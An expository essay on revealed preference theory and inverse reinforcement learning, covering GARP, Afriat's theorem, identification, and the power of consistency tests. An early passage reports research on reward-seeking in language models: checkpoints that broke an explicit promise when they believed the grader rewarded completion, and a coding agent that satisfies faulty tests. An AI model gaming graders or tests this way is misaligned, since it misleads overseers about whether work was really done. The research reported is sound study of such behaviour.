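# Inferring objectives from choices and from sparse outcome rewards: what revealed preference theory allows

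## What does it mean to infer an objective from choices or from scores?

Revealed preference theory, a part of economics, studies what choices can show about the preferences behind them. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another gives some evidence of which she prefers. Given enough purchases, an economist can check whether a single set of preferences accounts for all of them, and can then try to work out what those preferences are. The method also works on agents that cannot answer questions. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to radars that adjust their signals to whatever they are tracking. A drone varies its manoeuvres, which play the role of prices, and an analyst records the radar's responses to find out whether the radar is maximising anything and, if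 so, what.

Many decisions come in long sequences that are often judged only at the end. A chess player makes forty moves and gets one result. An AI system that repairs a program may edit dozens of files before someone runs the tests and records a pass or a fail. We can still ask the economist's questions of whether any objective fits the record and how many do, but the record contains less information because one number summarizes the whole sequence.

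### Three inferences

"Inferring the objective" can mean three different things, depending on whose objective is at issue and what evidence there is.

To infer an objective from choices, an analyst assumes that the agent picks what serves its own objective best, or nearly best, and looks for an objective that would explain the observed choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large example. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other, without having to ask them. Recommendations based on that estimate improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

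Inference from scores uses an evaluator's scores of finished work to infer the intended objective, meaning what the evaluator wants achieved rather than what the scores happen to measure. In chess there is little to infer, since a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and those numbers are the whole aim of the game. Most tasks are less clear-cut. Rawat and Rust repeat an observation by Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what to reward when the task is to clean a table or scramble an egg. A cook can taste the egg and score it, though she might struggle to list what went into the score. Her scores would be just as informative about her taste if a machine with no aims had made the egg, because the inference does not depend on the maker's aims.

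Inference from training also starts with scores, but it aims to identify the objective that a trained system ends up pursuing. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Many objectives can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The paper itself is about language models and their graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. A model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

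To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, teaching one that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a task. The models were checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The evidence comes from one training run, but it shows that behaviour can depend heavily on beliefs about the grader, which a record of high scores would not have revealed.

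The scores can also favour an objective that nobody intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that stands in for a human judge. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that wants to pass only the correct ones earns less than an agent that will also satisfy the faulty ones. So someone who knew exactly what the developers wanted and every score the agent received could still be unsure what the agent wants.

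### Choices and utility

*Choice data* are a finite list of menus, each with the option that the agent chose from it. A menu can be a short list, such as tea or coffee, or a budget, which contains everything the shopper could afford at that week's prices. A *utility function* gives every option a number. It *rationalises* the choice data if each chosen option's number is at least as high as that of every other option on its menu. A utility function can rationalise foolish or harmful choices in this sense, as well as sensible ones.

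This definition alone doesn't rule out any purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises any purchases, because nothing on any menu beats the chosen option. An assumption is *testable* if some possible data would contradict it. The assumption that a shopper maximises some utility function becomes testable once the economist adds that more of any good is always better.

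Two purchases can be enough to show that no single utility function in which more is better explains a shopper's choices. Suppose that in week one apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and the shopper spends 7 on three apples and one loaf. In week two apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she spends 7 on one apple and three loaves. At week-one prices the week-two basket would have cost only 5, so she could have bought it plus another apple for 7. She chose three apples and one loaf over that larger basket, so her choice must have higher utility than one apple and three loaves. At week-two prices she could have bought the week-one basket plus another loaf for 7, so by the same reasoning the week-two basket must have the higher utility. Each basket would need more utility than the other, which is impossible. Afriat's theorem extends this check to any finite number of purchases.

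### Why passing the test does not settle the objective

Data that pass such a test may still fit many different objectives. Suppose someone chooses tea from a menu of tea and coffee, and coffee from a menu of coffee and water, and assume she is never indifferent between two drinks. Utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water fit her choices, but so do utilities of 100, 2 and 1. The *candidate set*, which economists call the identified set, is the set of all objectives that fit the data under the stated assumptions. Here it contains every assignment of utilities that ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water.

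An objective is *identified* up to a given kind of transformation if any candidate in the set can be turned into any other by a transformation of that kind. In the example, this is any change of the numbers that keeps their order. The choices supply *ordinal* information, which ranks the options, but no *cardinal* information, which would also compare the sizes of the differences, so the analyst cannot tell whether she likes tea a little more than coffee or much more. If the analyst adds juice, which was never on a menu, even the ranking is no longer identified, because juice ranks first in some candidates and last in others. For this reason Krishnamurthy considers a single best-fitting utility function of little use and recommends drawing predictions from the whole set.

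Conversely, assumptions can identify an objective without being testable. Economists often assume that influences the observer cannot see push each choice one way or the other at random. In the standard version, the logit model, the difference in utility between two options equals the logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies, once the analyst has fixed the size of the random influences. If someone drinks tea on three days out of four and coffee on the fourth, the ratio is 3, so the difference is log 3, or about 1.1. If the analyst sets the utility of coffee at zero, the utility of tea is about 1.1 and the candidate set has one member. But any other mix of tea and coffee would have produced a different number, so no such record could have counted against the assumptions. A different assumption about the random influences would also have produced a different number from the same record.

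Rawat and Rust warn of the same problem in sequential decisions, where a model that fits the observed behaviour perfectly can still yield the wrong rewards if an assumption of this sort is wrong. A precise answer does not show that the data support the assumptions used to get it.

### States, rewards and returns

Describing sequential decisions requires a few more terms, most of them standard in reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. (Economists more often use "policy" to mean a tax or a regulation.) A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions from start to end.

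A *reward function* gives a number to each step, usually to each state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let it depend on the next state as well. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

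With rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Without discounting it is 3.

An evaluator may report much less than this. A *process reward* is a number for each step of a trajectory, as when a chess teacher marks every move. An *outcome reward* is a single number given at the end, like the result of the game. Outcome rewards are called sparse because most steps get no number. They also take little effort to give, since the evaluator only has to look at the finished work.

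The older vocabulary of choice still applies here, because the actions available to the agent in a state form a menu. But an action matters partly for where it leads. A chess player who gives up her queen may still value it, so an observer inferring her objective from that move has to consider the moves she expected to follow.

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that maps each possible reward function to the data it would generate. If R* is the true reward function and the data are unlimited, the candidates are all the reward functions R with f(R) = f(R*). More data of the same kind cannot shrink this set. If every candidate has the same best policies, any candidate is enough for finding a good policy, but we still can't tell from the data which one describes what the agent or the evaluator cares about.

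### A program repair in two steps

We can compare these ideas using an agent that has to repair a faulty program. The agent starts in state s1, where it can write a general fix (action a), which leads to state sA, or a patch fitted to the existing tests (action b), which leads to state sB. In either state it can then check the work (c) or submit at once (d). We name each trajectory by its two actions, so ac means that the agent wrote the general fix and then checked it.

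The person who ordered the repair has an intended objective, which gives each trajectory a return. The return is not discounted because there are only two steps. The evaluator gives a 1 ("pass") when the return is at least 2 and a 0 ("fail") otherwise.

| Trajectory | First action | Second action | Intended return | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | general fix | check | 3 | pass (1) |
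| ad | general fix | submit at once | 1 | fail (0) |
| bc | patch fitted to the tests | check | 2 | pass (1) |
| bd | patch fitted to the tests | submit at once | 0 | fail (0) |

The evaluator in this example makes no mistakes, but it reports only which side of the line a return falls on. Someone who sees the last column does not see the one before it.

### Two lineages

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. His weak axiom rules out the simplest contradiction, in which a consumer reveals a preference for one bundle over another and on another occasion reveals the reverse. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the ban to longer chains of choices that lead back to their starting point. According to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), both men assumed that an observer could know the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what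 she would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat took up the realistic case of a finite list of purchases and found the exact condition under which a utility function can explain it. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 supplied complete proofs and made the approach easier to follow. Varian also gave the condition its present name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which requires that the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one of the preferences is strict.

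In machine learning, this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998. The task is to infer a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Because this set is large, a difficulty they called degeneracy, they proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. Econometricians had already been working for years on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice. Daniel McFadden's 1973 model covered single choices with random influences, John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987, and in 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a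 way to estimate such models with far less computation. Rawat and Rust conclude that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

Economists infer preferences to predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then computed what would happen under lower taxes. Engineers mostly want a reward function for training a machine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also contrasts the two fields' main concerns. For econometricians, the defining difficulty is identification, or whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same data. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually owned the simulator that produces their data, and have worried more about computing time.

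Krishnamurthy brings together classical inverse reinforcement learning and revealed preference methods, which differ in what they assume. Classical inverse reinforcement learning, in his account, starts from a policy that the analyst assumes is optimal and works out which rewards are consistent with that. Revealed preference methods first check whether the behaviour is consistent with maximising any utility function of the stated kind, and compute the set of candidates only if it is. Without that check, an analyst can infer a reward function for an agent that was not maximising anything.

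## When can a finite set of choices be explained by a utility function?

Any test of utility maximisation has to rule out the constant utility function, which fits all choice data. Requiring a non-constant function isn't enough. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, mentions a function that also fits any purchases because it assigns 1 to every bundle the shopper bought and 0 to everything else.

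The usual remedy is to assume *local non-satiation*, which means that close to any bundle there is a slightly better one. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost less. She could also have afforded any bundle close enough to y, including one slightly better than y. She bought x anyway, so x is at least as good as that better bundle and therefore strictly better than y. The constant function and the 1-or-0 function both violate the assumption, because neither ranks any nearby bundle above one she bought.

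### From pairs of purchases to cycles

When a shopper buys one bundle and another would have cost the same or less, economists take the purchase to reveal a preference for the first over the second. If the second would have cost less, the revealed preference is strict.

Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and the shopper buys two loaves. Later apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and she buys two apples. She spends 4 each time, although the other bundle would cost only 2. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle she bought over the other one, so no locally non-satiated utility function rationalises both.

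Samuelson's weak axiom forbids such reversals between any two different bundles, whether or not the preferences are strict. With three or more goods, purchases can pass this check and still contradict each other. Suppose a shopper buys one kilo of a single food each week:

| Week | Price of rice | Price of beans | Price of oats | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | rice |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | beans |
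| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | oats |

She reveals a strict preference for rice over beans, then for beans over oats, then for oats over rice. No two weeks' choices contradict each other, but no utility function can fit all three preferences, because rice would need a higher utility than itself. Houthakker's version, the *strong axiom*, forbids cycles of every length. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough, a result that Dziewulski and colleagues trace to a 1958 paper by Rose.

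GARP allows ties. Suppose apples and loaves both cost 1, and a shopper buys two apples one week and two loaves the next. Each purchase reveals a preference for the bundle she bought over the other, which violates the weak and strong axioms. But she may be indifferent between them, and a utility function that counts items rationalises both purchases. This is why GARP forbids only cycles with a strict link. The strong axiom is still the right test of the narrower hypothesis that the shopper has a single best bundle on every budget.

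### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a locally non-satiated utility function satisfies GARP, since otherwise some bundle would need more utility than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t, xₜ for the bundle the shopper bought, and pₜ·x for what a bundle x would have cost at those prices. For any finite list of purchases, the following conditions are equivalent:

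1. A locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for all s and t

   uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

The inequalities in the third condition are the *Afriat inequalities*. The number uₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the utility of one more unit of money at purchase t. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t, and it is negative if bundle s was cheaper. The utility of bundle s can therefore exceed that of bundle t by at most λₜ times the extra cost. If bundle s was cheaper, its utility must be lower than that of bundle t by at least λₜ times the saving.

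An example from Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, has three purchases of two goods, which we can again call apples and loaves:

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 |

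Purchase 1 reveals a preference for bundle 1 over the other two, and purchase 2 reveals a preference for bundle 2 over bundle 3. At purchase 3 both other bundles were too expensive, so it reveals no preference for bundle 3 over either of them. The revealed preferences contain no cycle, so GARP holds.

To find the numbers, we can follow the simpler of the proofs in Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*. It sets aside a purchase at which every other bundle cost more than the one the shopper bought, then does the same with the purchases that remain. Here purchase 3 goes first and purchase 2 next, which leaves purchase 1. We then put them back in the opposite order:

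- For purchase 1 we can choose freely, say u₁ = 2 and λ₁ = 1.
- Bundle 2 cost the same as bundle 1 at purchase 1, so u₂ can be at most 2. We take u₂ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.
- Bundle 3 was cheaper by 2 at both of those purchases, so u₃ can be at most 0. We take u₃ = 0.
- At purchase 3, bundle 1 cost 4 more and bundle 2 cost 1 more. Both have a utility of 2, so we need 2 ≤ 4λ₃ and 2 ≤ λ₃. We take λ₃ = 2.

The last step always works because every extra cost at a purchase we set aside is positive, so a large enough λ satisfies every inequality.

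### Building the utility function

Each purchase now supplies a linear function of the bundle, uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). The utility of a bundle is the smallest of these values:

U(x) = minₜ { uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) }.

For a apples and b loaves, the three purchases give

U(a, b) = min { a + 2b − 4, 2a + 2b − 6, 4a + 2b − 10 }.

The bundle (4, 1) gets the smallest of 2, 4 and 8, which is 2. The bundle (2, 2) gets 2 and (2, 1) gets 0, so all three have the utilities we chose. The Afriat inequalities ensure this match because they require that, at each bundle the shopper bought, no other purchase's linear function is lower than the one for that bundle.

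The function also rationalises the purchases. If the shopper could have afforded x at purchase t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so the t-th linear function is at most uₜ at x, and so is the minimum. Each linear function is continuous and increasing in every good, so their minimum is too. The minimum is also concave, so a bundle halfway between two others has at least the average of their utilities.

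### Why the absence of cycles is enough

The method needs a purchase at which every other remaining bundle cost more than the one chosen. If there is none, then from every purchase we can step to another remaining bundle that cost no more at the time, and repeat from the purchase of that bundle. The list is finite, so we eventually return to an earlier purchase, which completes a cycle of revealed preferences. Under GARP, each bundle in the cycle must have cost exactly as much as the next one when it was bought. Fostel and colleagues handle these ties with a second version of the argument, because raising λ does not help when the extra cost is zero.

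They also describe the theorem as a fact about networks. Each purchase is a point, and the label on the arrow from t to s is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t. GARP rules out any loop of arrows whose labels are all zero or negative, with at least one negative. The Afriat inequalities have a solution when we can multiply the labels on the arrows leaving each point by a positive number, its λ, so that no loop has a negative total.

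In the example, the arrow from purchase 2 to purchase 3 has the label −2 and the arrow back has the label 1. This loop totals −1, so the inequalities have no solution if every λ is 1. Doubling the labels on the arrows that leave purchase 3 brings the total to 0, which is why λ₃ had to be at least 2. Rescaling doesn't work for the shopper who always bought the more expensive good, because both of her arrows have the label −2 and their total stays negative when the labels are multiplied by positive λs.

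### Checking the data by computer

Ten purchases already allow about 1.1 million possible cycles, so checking the Afriat inequalities is easier than looking for forbidden cycles one by one. Because the prices and quantities are known, the inequalities are linear in the unknown u's and λ's. An analyst can therefore use *linear programming*, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. Linear programming usually also maximises or minimises something, but here the analyst only needs to know whether a solution exists. Multiplying all the numbers in a solution by the same positive constant gives another solution, so the program can require each λ to be at least 1. For 25 purchases, it has 50 unknowns and 600 inequalities between pairs.

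If there is no solution, some combination of the inequalities adds up to a contradiction. Fostel and colleagues give a second proof of the theorem by showing that this contradiction always contains a cycle that GARP forbids. Diewert proposed the linear program in 1973. Varian's later, faster method records which bundles each purchase reveals to be worse, directly or through a chain, and then looks for any pair with a strict preference in the opposite direction. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

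### Which properties the data can test

The theorem's first condition requires only a locally non-satiated utility function, while the fourth requires one that is also continuous, concave and strictly increasing. Since the two conditions are equivalent, no finite list of purchases at ordinary prices can rule out the second kind of function without also ruling out the first.

Concavity is the surprising property, since many people would rather have four apples or four loaves than two of each. To reveal that preference, a shopper would have to buy four apples when two of each cost less, and on another occasion buy four loaves when two of each cost less. But the mixed bundle is the midpoint of the other two, so its cost is halfway between theirs. If it cost less than four apples, four loaves cost less still. Her first purchase would then reveal a strict preference for four apples over four loaves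 and her second the reverse, which GARP forbids. Samuelson wrote that the points on a consumer's indifference curves that reflect such preferences "are shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase Polisson and Renou borrow for their title.

They add that the result depends on the freedom to stretch the utility numbers while keeping their order. Theories of choice between gambles often allow much less freedom, and concavity can be tested in those theories.

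Prices that change with quantity can also make concavity testable. Forges and Minelli showed in 2009 that when budgets are not linear, choices still satisfy GARP exactly when a continuous, increasing utility function can explain them, but that function need not be concave. Suppose apples cost 2 each, while loaves cost 1 each for the first two and 5 each after that. A shopper buys four apples for 8, when two of each would have cost 6. The next week the two goods swap prices and she buys four loaves. GARP holds because each purchase would have cost 12 in the other week, when she spent only 8. But she turned down the cheaper bundle of two of each both times, so no increasing, concave utility function can explain her choices. Dziewulski and colleagues note that concavity is again untestable if the cost of a bundle is a concave function of the quantities, as with bulk discounts.

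Even choices made at ordinary prices can rule out a smooth utility function. If a shopper buys the same bundle, containing some of every good, at two different sets of relative prices, her choices can satisfy GARP, but her utility function must have a kink at that bundle.

Afriat's theorem also assumes that goods are divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone who can buy only whole units. She buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Her choices violate GARP, yet the total number of units is a utility function that rationalises both purchases, because the money she would have saved by choosing the cheaper good each time is too little to buy another unit. If she can spend leftover money on another good that is divisible, GARP is a valid test again.

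Reny extends the theorem to infinite lists of purchases. GARP is still necessary and sufficient, and when it holds, the purchases can be explained by an increasing utility function for which a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. However, some of these infinite lists rule out every concave function, and some rule out every continuous one. It also follows that if no utility function can explain what a consumer would buy at every possible budget, some finite set of her purchases would prove it.

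### When a pass is weak evidence

Suppose the shopper from the first example faces the same prices with the same 4 to spend, but now buys the cheaper good each time: (4, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 8 on the other occasion, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, and GARP holds. The Afriat inequalities are easy to satisfy, for example with u = 4 and λ = 1 for both purchases, which gives

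U(a, b) = min { a + 2b, 2a + b }.

Many other functions also fit.

Passing the test means little here. Once she had bought four apples on the first occasion, nothing she bought on the second could have violated GARP, because she could not afford four apples then. Before her first choice, a violation was possible, but only if she spent more than two-thirds of her money on the more expensive good each time. Someone who picked a random point on each budget line would do that with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

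The *power* of a revealed preference test is the probability that it detects behaviour that does not come from maximising utility. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this into a standard measure of power. The analyst simulates many such consumers on the actual budgets and calculates the share that violate GARP. The power is 1/9, or about 11 per cent, for the two budgets above, and zero if one budget lies wholly inside the other.

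Adding budgets that cross each other raises the power of the test. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) uses 25 budgets, on which 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares two experiments in which people violated GARP much less often than random choosers. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange, and 9 per cent violated GARP, compared with 75 per cent of random choosers. In the other, participants traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44 per cent violated GARP, compared with 91 per cent of random choosers.

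Uniformly random choice may not represent well how people actually fail to maximise utility. Andreoni and colleagues suggest also simulating participants by randomly drawing, for each budget, one of the choices that real participants made from it. If everyone in a group spends all their money on the cheaper good, no mixture of their choices on our two budgets can violate GARP, so the power by this measure is zero. If choices cluster near the point where the budgets cross, the power can be higher than under uniformly random choice.

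The test also weakens as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their example with two crossing budgets, the share is 40/49, or about 82 per cent, and adding a third good raises it to about 95 per cent. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying between goods. To violate GARP, a shopper has to tilt at least one of her baskets towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. When there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money too evenly for that.

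The effect is large for realistic numbers of goods and purchases. In simulations with price variation taken from grocery purchases in Denver, ten random purchases of 11 goods pass the test more than 95 per cent of the time. With fifty purchases, the pass rate reaches 95 per cent by 20 goods. Stronger assumptions restore some of the test's power. If the analyst assumes that 24 goods fall into six groups of four, and that preferences within a group do not depend on the goods outside it, the pass rate for ten random purchases falls from almost 100 per cent to at most 7 per cent. But a shopper who fails this stricter test may still have been maximising a utility function that doesn't divide up in this way.

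### Measuring how badly the data fail

But GARP is also strict, since one small slip among hundreds of purchases is enough to fail it. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how serious a failure is, now called the *critical cost-efficiency index* (CCEI). For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and eventually no forbidden cycle is left. The index is the highest value of e that leaves no forbidden cycle or, if there is no highest value, the upper limit of such values.

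The shopper who bought (0, 2) and then (2, 0) spent 4 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 2. For any e above 0.5, each purchase still reveals a strict preference over the other bundle. At exactly 0.5 both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.5. If her utility is the total number of apples and loaves, she spent 4 each time to get a utility of 2, and could have got the same utility for 2 by buying the cheaper good. The shopper in the introduction spent 7 each time when the other bundle would have cost 5, so her index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

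An analyst can compute the index by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie and checking GARP each time. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper buys (2, 0) at prices (1, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2). The bundles cost the same on the first occasion, and on the second she spent 4 when the other bundle would have cost 2, so her choices form a forbidden cycle. But any e below 1 removes the first link and breaks the cycle, so the index is still 1. The index depends on the weakest link in each cycle, which here is a tie, so the second purchase doesn't lower it even though that purchase looks wasteful.

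Researchers often accept an index of 0.95 or more as close enough to maximising. In the gambling experiment, this threshold cut the share of participants who failed from 44 to 14 per cent. It also cut the share of random choosers who failed from 91 to 80 per cent, and in the money-sharing experiment from 75 to 59 per cent. An index of 0.95 is therefore good evidence of maximising only on budgets where random choices would usually score much lower.

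*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) deals with both problems by reversing the burden of proof. Its statistical test starts from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, and concludes that she approximately maximises utility only if the data reject that hypothesis. If almost any purchases she could have made would be consistent with utility maximisation, their consistency doesn't count as evidence that she maximises utility.

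### Menus without prices

Many choices involve no prices or quantities. The program-repairing agent from the introduction, for example, has four possible trajectories, and we cannot say that one contains more of everything than another. In 1966 Marcel Richter proved a theorem that applies to menus of any kind. It needs more data than Afriat's theorem, because the analyst must know every option the agent finds acceptable on each menu. Any option the agent leaves out is then strictly worse than those it accepts.

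Richter's condition, the *congruence axiom*, has the same form as GARP: it rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict link. Here, a link is strict if the agent accepted one option and rejected the other from the same menu. The condition holds exactly when some complete and consistent ranking puts exactly the accepted options at the top of every menu. If there are finitely many options, numbering them by rank gives a utility function.

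Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. An analyst who sees only these picks can explain them with a constant utility function, because the person may be indifferent among all three drinks. If the analyst also knows that the person strictly preferred each pick to the alternative, the preferences form a cycle and no utility function fits.

Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) write in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that the traditions that grew out of Afriat's and Richter's theorems had little contact with each other. They prove a theorem that covers both. Like Afriat's, it applies when the analyst sees only some of the acceptable options, and like Richter's, it allows menus of any kind. It adds a *dominance ordering*, a partial ranking that the analyst assumes in advance. For shopping baskets, this can be the rule that more of every good is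 better.

When the agent chooses x from a menu, it reveals a preference for x over every option on the menu and anything those options dominate. If the domination is strict, so is the revealed preference. A ranking that fits the choices and respects the dominance ordering exists exactly when no cycle of revealed preferences includes a strict one. If there are also finitely many choices, and the menus and the ordering meet some technical conditions, a continuous utility function exists. With the ordering for shopping baskets, this gives Afriat's result, except that the utility function need not be concave.

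A different ordering can make the test stricter. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a coin toss decides which of two assets pays 1 per unit. The first asset costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1. An investor with 2 to spend buys one unit of the first, which gives her an even chance of 1. She could have bought two units of the second for an even chance of 2. A single purchase can't violate GARP, and some increasing utility function rationalises it, for instance one that values the first asset far more than the second. But if the analyst assumes that a better chance of more money is always preferable, this one choice fails the test. With no dominance ordering and only one observed choice from each menu, no link is strict, so every record passes.

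## How much of the utility function do consistent choices determine?

The shopper who bought four apples at prices (1, 2) and four loaves at prices (2, 1) passed the test, but her purchases do not show which of the two bundles she likes better. Write u₁ for the utility of the four apples and u₂ for that of the four loaves. Each bundle would have cost 4 more than she spent on the other occasion, so the Afriat inequalities are

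u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁.

Whatever numbers we choose for u₁ and u₂, large enough λs satisfy both inequalities. Either bundle can therefore be the better one, by any margin. Two simple functions that fit are

U(a, b) = 3a + 2b and V(a, b) = 2a + 3b.

At prices (1, 2), a unit of money buys apples worth 3 under U or loaves worth 1, so she should spend everything on apples. At prices (2, 1), it buys apples worth 1.5 or loaves worth 2, so she should buy only loaves. Maximizing V leads to the same choices. But under U the four apples are worth 12 and the four loaves 8, and under V these values are reversed. The choices also fit any utility function that values each apple at a fixed number of loaves between one half and two.

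Depending on the new prices, the same data can determine the next purchase exactly or not restrict it at all. Krishnamurthy predicts the next purchase by listing every bundle that would keep the record consistent with GARP. Suppose the shopper has 4 to spend at new prices (1, 3). She could spend it all on four apples. Any other way of spending it all includes some loaves and would have cost less than 4 at the old prices (1, 2), when she chose four apples. Buying such a bundle now would reverse a strict preference, so the only consistent prediction is four apples. At prices (1, 1), every way of spending the 4 is consistent.

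Krishnamurthy lists several ways for engineers who need a single utility function to pick one from the middle of the set of solutions to the Afriat inequalities, but the purchases support that solution no better than any other in the set.

### Varian's bounds

In 1982 Varian asked which bundles must be better or worse than a given bundle, including bundles the shopper never bought. He considered all the prices at which she could buy a bundle x without violating GARP. If she would reveal a strict preference for x over y at every such price, directly or through a chain of earlier purchases, then y is in the *revealed worse set* of x, and x is in the *revealed preferred set* of y. The indifference curve through a bundle, which joins all the bundles that are exactly as good, should run between that bundle's revealed worse and revealed preferred sets.

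Compare a mixed bundle of one and a half apples and one and a half loaves with a bundle of two loaves. Neither contains the other, and our shopper bought neither. Imagine that she buys the mixed bundle:

- If two loaves cost less than the mixed bundle at those prices, she reveals a strict preference for the mixed bundle.
- If they do not, a loaf must cost at least three times as much as an apple. Four apples then cost less than the mixed bundle, so she reveals a strict preference for it over four apples. She has already revealed a preference for four apples over two loaves, which would also have cost 4 at prices (1, 2).

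Either way, the mixed bundle comes out above the two loaves.

*Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016) showed that this reasoning has a hidden assumption, that the shopper would buy the mixed bundle at some prices. Suppose she cares mostly about whichever good she has more of, and her utility is the larger of the two quantities plus a tenth of the smaller. This function is strictly increasing and rationalises both of her purchases, yet it gives 1.65 to the mixed bundle and 2 to the two loaves. Whatever the prices, she would never buy the mixed bundle, because she could do better by spending the money on one good, so what she would reveal by buying it is irrelevant.

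Varian's bounds are valid if preferences are *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. Purchases at ordinary prices that satisfy GARP can never disprove this assumption, just as they can never disprove concavity. An analyst who uses the bounds therefore gets part of the ranking from the purchases and part from the assumption.

The difference matters for predictions about risk. In an example from Halevy and colleagues, an investor has made two purchases of assets that pay out in one of two equally likely situations. Varian's bounds imply that she prefers a certain 1.39 to an even chance of 0.39 or 1.806. But an investor who particularly enjoys large wins could make the same purchases and still prefer the gamble.

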